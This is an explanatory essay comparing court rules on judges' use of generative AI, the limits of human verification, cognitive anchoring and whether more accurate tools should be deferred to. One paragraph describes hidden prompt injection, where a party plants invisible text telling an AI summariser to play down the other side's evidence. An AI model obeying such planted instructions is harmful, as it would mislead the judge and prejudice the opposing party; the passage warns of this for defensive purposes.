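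In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a much stricter AI policy for its district courts in July 2025. Judges and staff may use only approved AI tools, and they may not use them to reach findings, grant relief or produce an order or judgment. The courts must also record each use of AI and how a person verified the result.

Quebec's four levels of court issued joint guidelines on 31 August 2026, after questions about a decision that cited nonexistent cases. The Superior Court of Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* are recommendations, though some of their wording is absolute. Under them, judges should not use AI to reason about the law, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or write the analytical part of a decision.

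| Courts | AI for reasoning or drafting rulings | Checking | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Not recommended for legal analysis | Check all output and read the underlying documents | No general duty |
| US federal courts | Do not delegate core functions | Verify all output | Consider it |
| California | Left largely to the judge | Take reasonable steps to verify | Consider it |
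| Quebec | Not recommended | Verify everything against the source | No duty |
| Kerala district courts | Forbidden for findings, orders and judgments | A person must verify | Internal record of each use |

### Forbid or verify?

Quebec and Kerala try to keep AI out of judicial decisions, while the American federal courts allow wider use if judges verify the output. According to The Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*, that court is also restrictive, accepting AI as an aid but excluding generative AI from judicial decision-making.

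The best argument for a prohibition is that verification requires judges to do what people in the experiments did badly. A judge who never sees an AI draft can't be anchored by it, and she has to work through the evidence to write her reasons. But a prohibition works only if people obey it, and Judge Neals's intern used AI despite his ban.

Quebec's courts list "ancrage cognitif" (cognitive anchoring) among the risks that judges must recognise, and they provide an optional checklist. It asks a judge whether she worked out her own analysis before consulting the AI tool, avoided using its text as a starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. Under the checklist, a judge who can't answer yes should not use the tool. The experiment with simulated criminal cases gives some support for deciding before consulting AI, though it also suggests that a judge may abandon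 a correct view once she sees the AI's answer.

Quebec permits judges fewer uses of AI than some reports suggest. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) states that judges may use AI to correct or rephrase text they have already written. The guidelines allow this for a speech, for example, but not for a draft judgment. They also advise judges not to give an AI tool their notes on a current case.

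The guidelines allow an AI summary of testimony if it is strictly descriptive. The tool may report who said what and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. If a witness testifies for 80 pages and the summary takes up two, the tool has to leave out nearly everything he said, which means treating some statements as more important than others. A judge who relied on the summary could miss an admission on page 61 even if every sentence in it was accurate. To prevent this, the guidelines require her to check the summary against the recording or transcript, though they acknowledge that checking may cancel out the time saved.

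Hidden instructions are another reason for caution with summaries. Both the Quebec courts and the Judiciary of England and Wales warn that a party can plant text in a document that a person won't see but an AI tool will read. An instruction to play down the other side's evidence could shape the summary, and a judge who trusted that summary would in effect be deferring to the party that planted the text.

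Quebec's position may change once it has its own AI tool. The guidelines leave room for specialised tools that the courts have rigorously evaluated, but state that none is available yet. The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial of AI agents by 22 volunteer judges from December 2025 to March 2026.

### Do these rules expect too much of people?

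Ben Green, who co-wrote two of the experiments on risk scores and deciding first, examined 41 human-oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that they expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do. He thinks such policies can also do harm, because they make a flawed tool look safe and shift the blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

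Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to explain why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency claims. For a court, this could mean testing whether judges catch the errors in faulty drafts for closed cases before allowing the tool in live ones.

One reply is that a judge hears from both parties, writes reasons and can be overturned on appeal, whereas a bank clerk who approves a computer's decision may be the only check on it. Human review in court could therefore miss many errors and still be part of a system that works reasonably well.

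How well the system corrects errors depends on whether the parties have good lawyers. Suppose AI drafts contain 100 serious errors, judges catch 50 of them, and every appeal succeeds. If both sides have good lawyers, the losing side might notice 30 of the other 50 errors and appeal in 20 cases, so 30 errors remain. If the losers have no lawyers, they might notice five and appeal in two cases, so 48 remain.

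The reply is also weaker for facts than for law. An appeal court can look up a statute as easily as the trial judge could, but it usually respects her findings about witnesses. If an AI summary misled her about the testimony, her reasons may still look sound to the appeal judges, who will assume that she listened to the witness more carefully than they can. Green's objection therefore still holds for summaries, though it is weaker for citations.

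Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, makes a related criticism of duties to verify. He studied the state's rules and professional guidance on AI and found repeated instructions to understand a tool's limits and review its output carefully. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how likely a reviewer was to catch them. Without such evidence for her own tool and task, a judge can't know whether to spend her time checking quotations or looking for missing precedents.

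Williams explains that the New York court system's technology division approves tools as technologically safe, not as suitable for any particular task. A judge could easily read more into the approval. The state's advisory committee has also said that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This principle is reasonable, but drafting includes choosing which facts to mention and which arguments to answer, so a judge who delegates it also delegates some judgment unless she has made those choices first.

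Williams uses *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, to illustrate the limits of written policies. A law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the task needed. That may be too generous to the lawyer, who could have found the errors by looking up the cases, without knowing the tool's error rate.

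Error rates matter more when checking takes a long time. Suppose a judge has an hour to check a long AI-generated memo. If tests showed that the tool seldom misquotes cases but misses a controlling case in one of every eight memos, she should spend most of the hour on her own search. Such tests would have to match her work closely. Williams points out that a tool may perform well on short documents and badly on long ones, or well on one state's law and badly on another's, and that its maker may change it without renaming it.

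Software can't yet take over the job of checking citations. Williams cites a test by Liu and colleagues (2026) of AI systems that look for false citations in legal briefs. The system that caught the most errors found 83 per cent of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. A judge who used it would still have to look up every flagged citation, and after many false alarms she might stop doing so.

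Williams thinks better evidence is possible because lawyers already have it for programs that search large collections for relevant documents. Those programs have known error rates, since people can check a sample and count the mistakes, and courts have accepted them for over a decade. A ruling is harder to check for errors because two competent judges may disagree about whether a draft gave a witness too little weight. A court would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

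### If the machine were more accurate

Judges have a legal duty to decide personally, even if the machine is better than they are. Whether that duty is a good one is a separate question. If a tool were right in 95 per cent of cases and judges in 85 per cent, requiring judges to think for themselves could lead to 10 more wrong decisions in every 100 cases.

It isn't obvious what "right" means in a contested case. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, by Posner and Saran, illustrates this with an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was given an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Posner and Saran varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. Other researchers had already given the same materials to American federal judges and to law students. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as the students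 had tended to do. The defendant's character swayed the judges, who paid less attention to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

Their post treats the resemblance to students as a limitation, assuming that experienced judges are better at the job. A sceptic could reply that the experiment shows judges bending the law for people they like. Both readings fit the data, because the experiment measured what influenced the decisions, not whether they were correct.

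In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran asked which state's law governs an accident, a question with a clearer legal answer. A newer model, GPT-5, reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges given the same problem had done so about half the time. This is better evidence that a machine can outperform judges, but only at applying a stated rule to short, agreed facts. In real cases, judges also have to work out which witness is lying and which facts matter. Posner himself told Wu in April 2026 that judges "just can't gamble with a technology that is not fully understood".

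Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deference can be wrong for reasons other than its results. They think someone who follows a machine despite seeing evidence against its recommendation gives up some of her own agency and fails in a duty to exercise human judgment. The agency argument is not very persuasive in court, where the judge's autonomy matters less than the prisoner's. The duty is a stronger reason because the judge owes it to the parties. A father who loses custody can reasonably want a person to have considered what he said and to be able to explain why it wasn't enough.

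Judges routinely defer to better-informed sources. A judge who can't calculate a lost pension will adopt an actuary's figure, and nobody thinks she has abandoned her duty. The parties know about the actuary, can question the actuary's method and can call another. A judge could treat an accurate AI tool in the same way if she disclosed its output and tested error rate before ruling and let both sides respond. Hidden deference would still be objectionable, however accurate the tool became, because the losing party would have had no chance to show that it got his case wrong.

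Widespread deference would also change how errors are distributed. Suppose judges make 100 mistakes in 1,000 housing cases, scattered among different kinds of tenants, and a tool makes only 50. If the tool misreads one common lease clause, all 50 could fall on tenants whose leases contain it, and every judge who followed the tool would repeat the mistake. A shared error is easier to correct once somebody finds it, since one appeal could settle the point for everyone, but judges who had stopped forming their own views would be less likely to find it.
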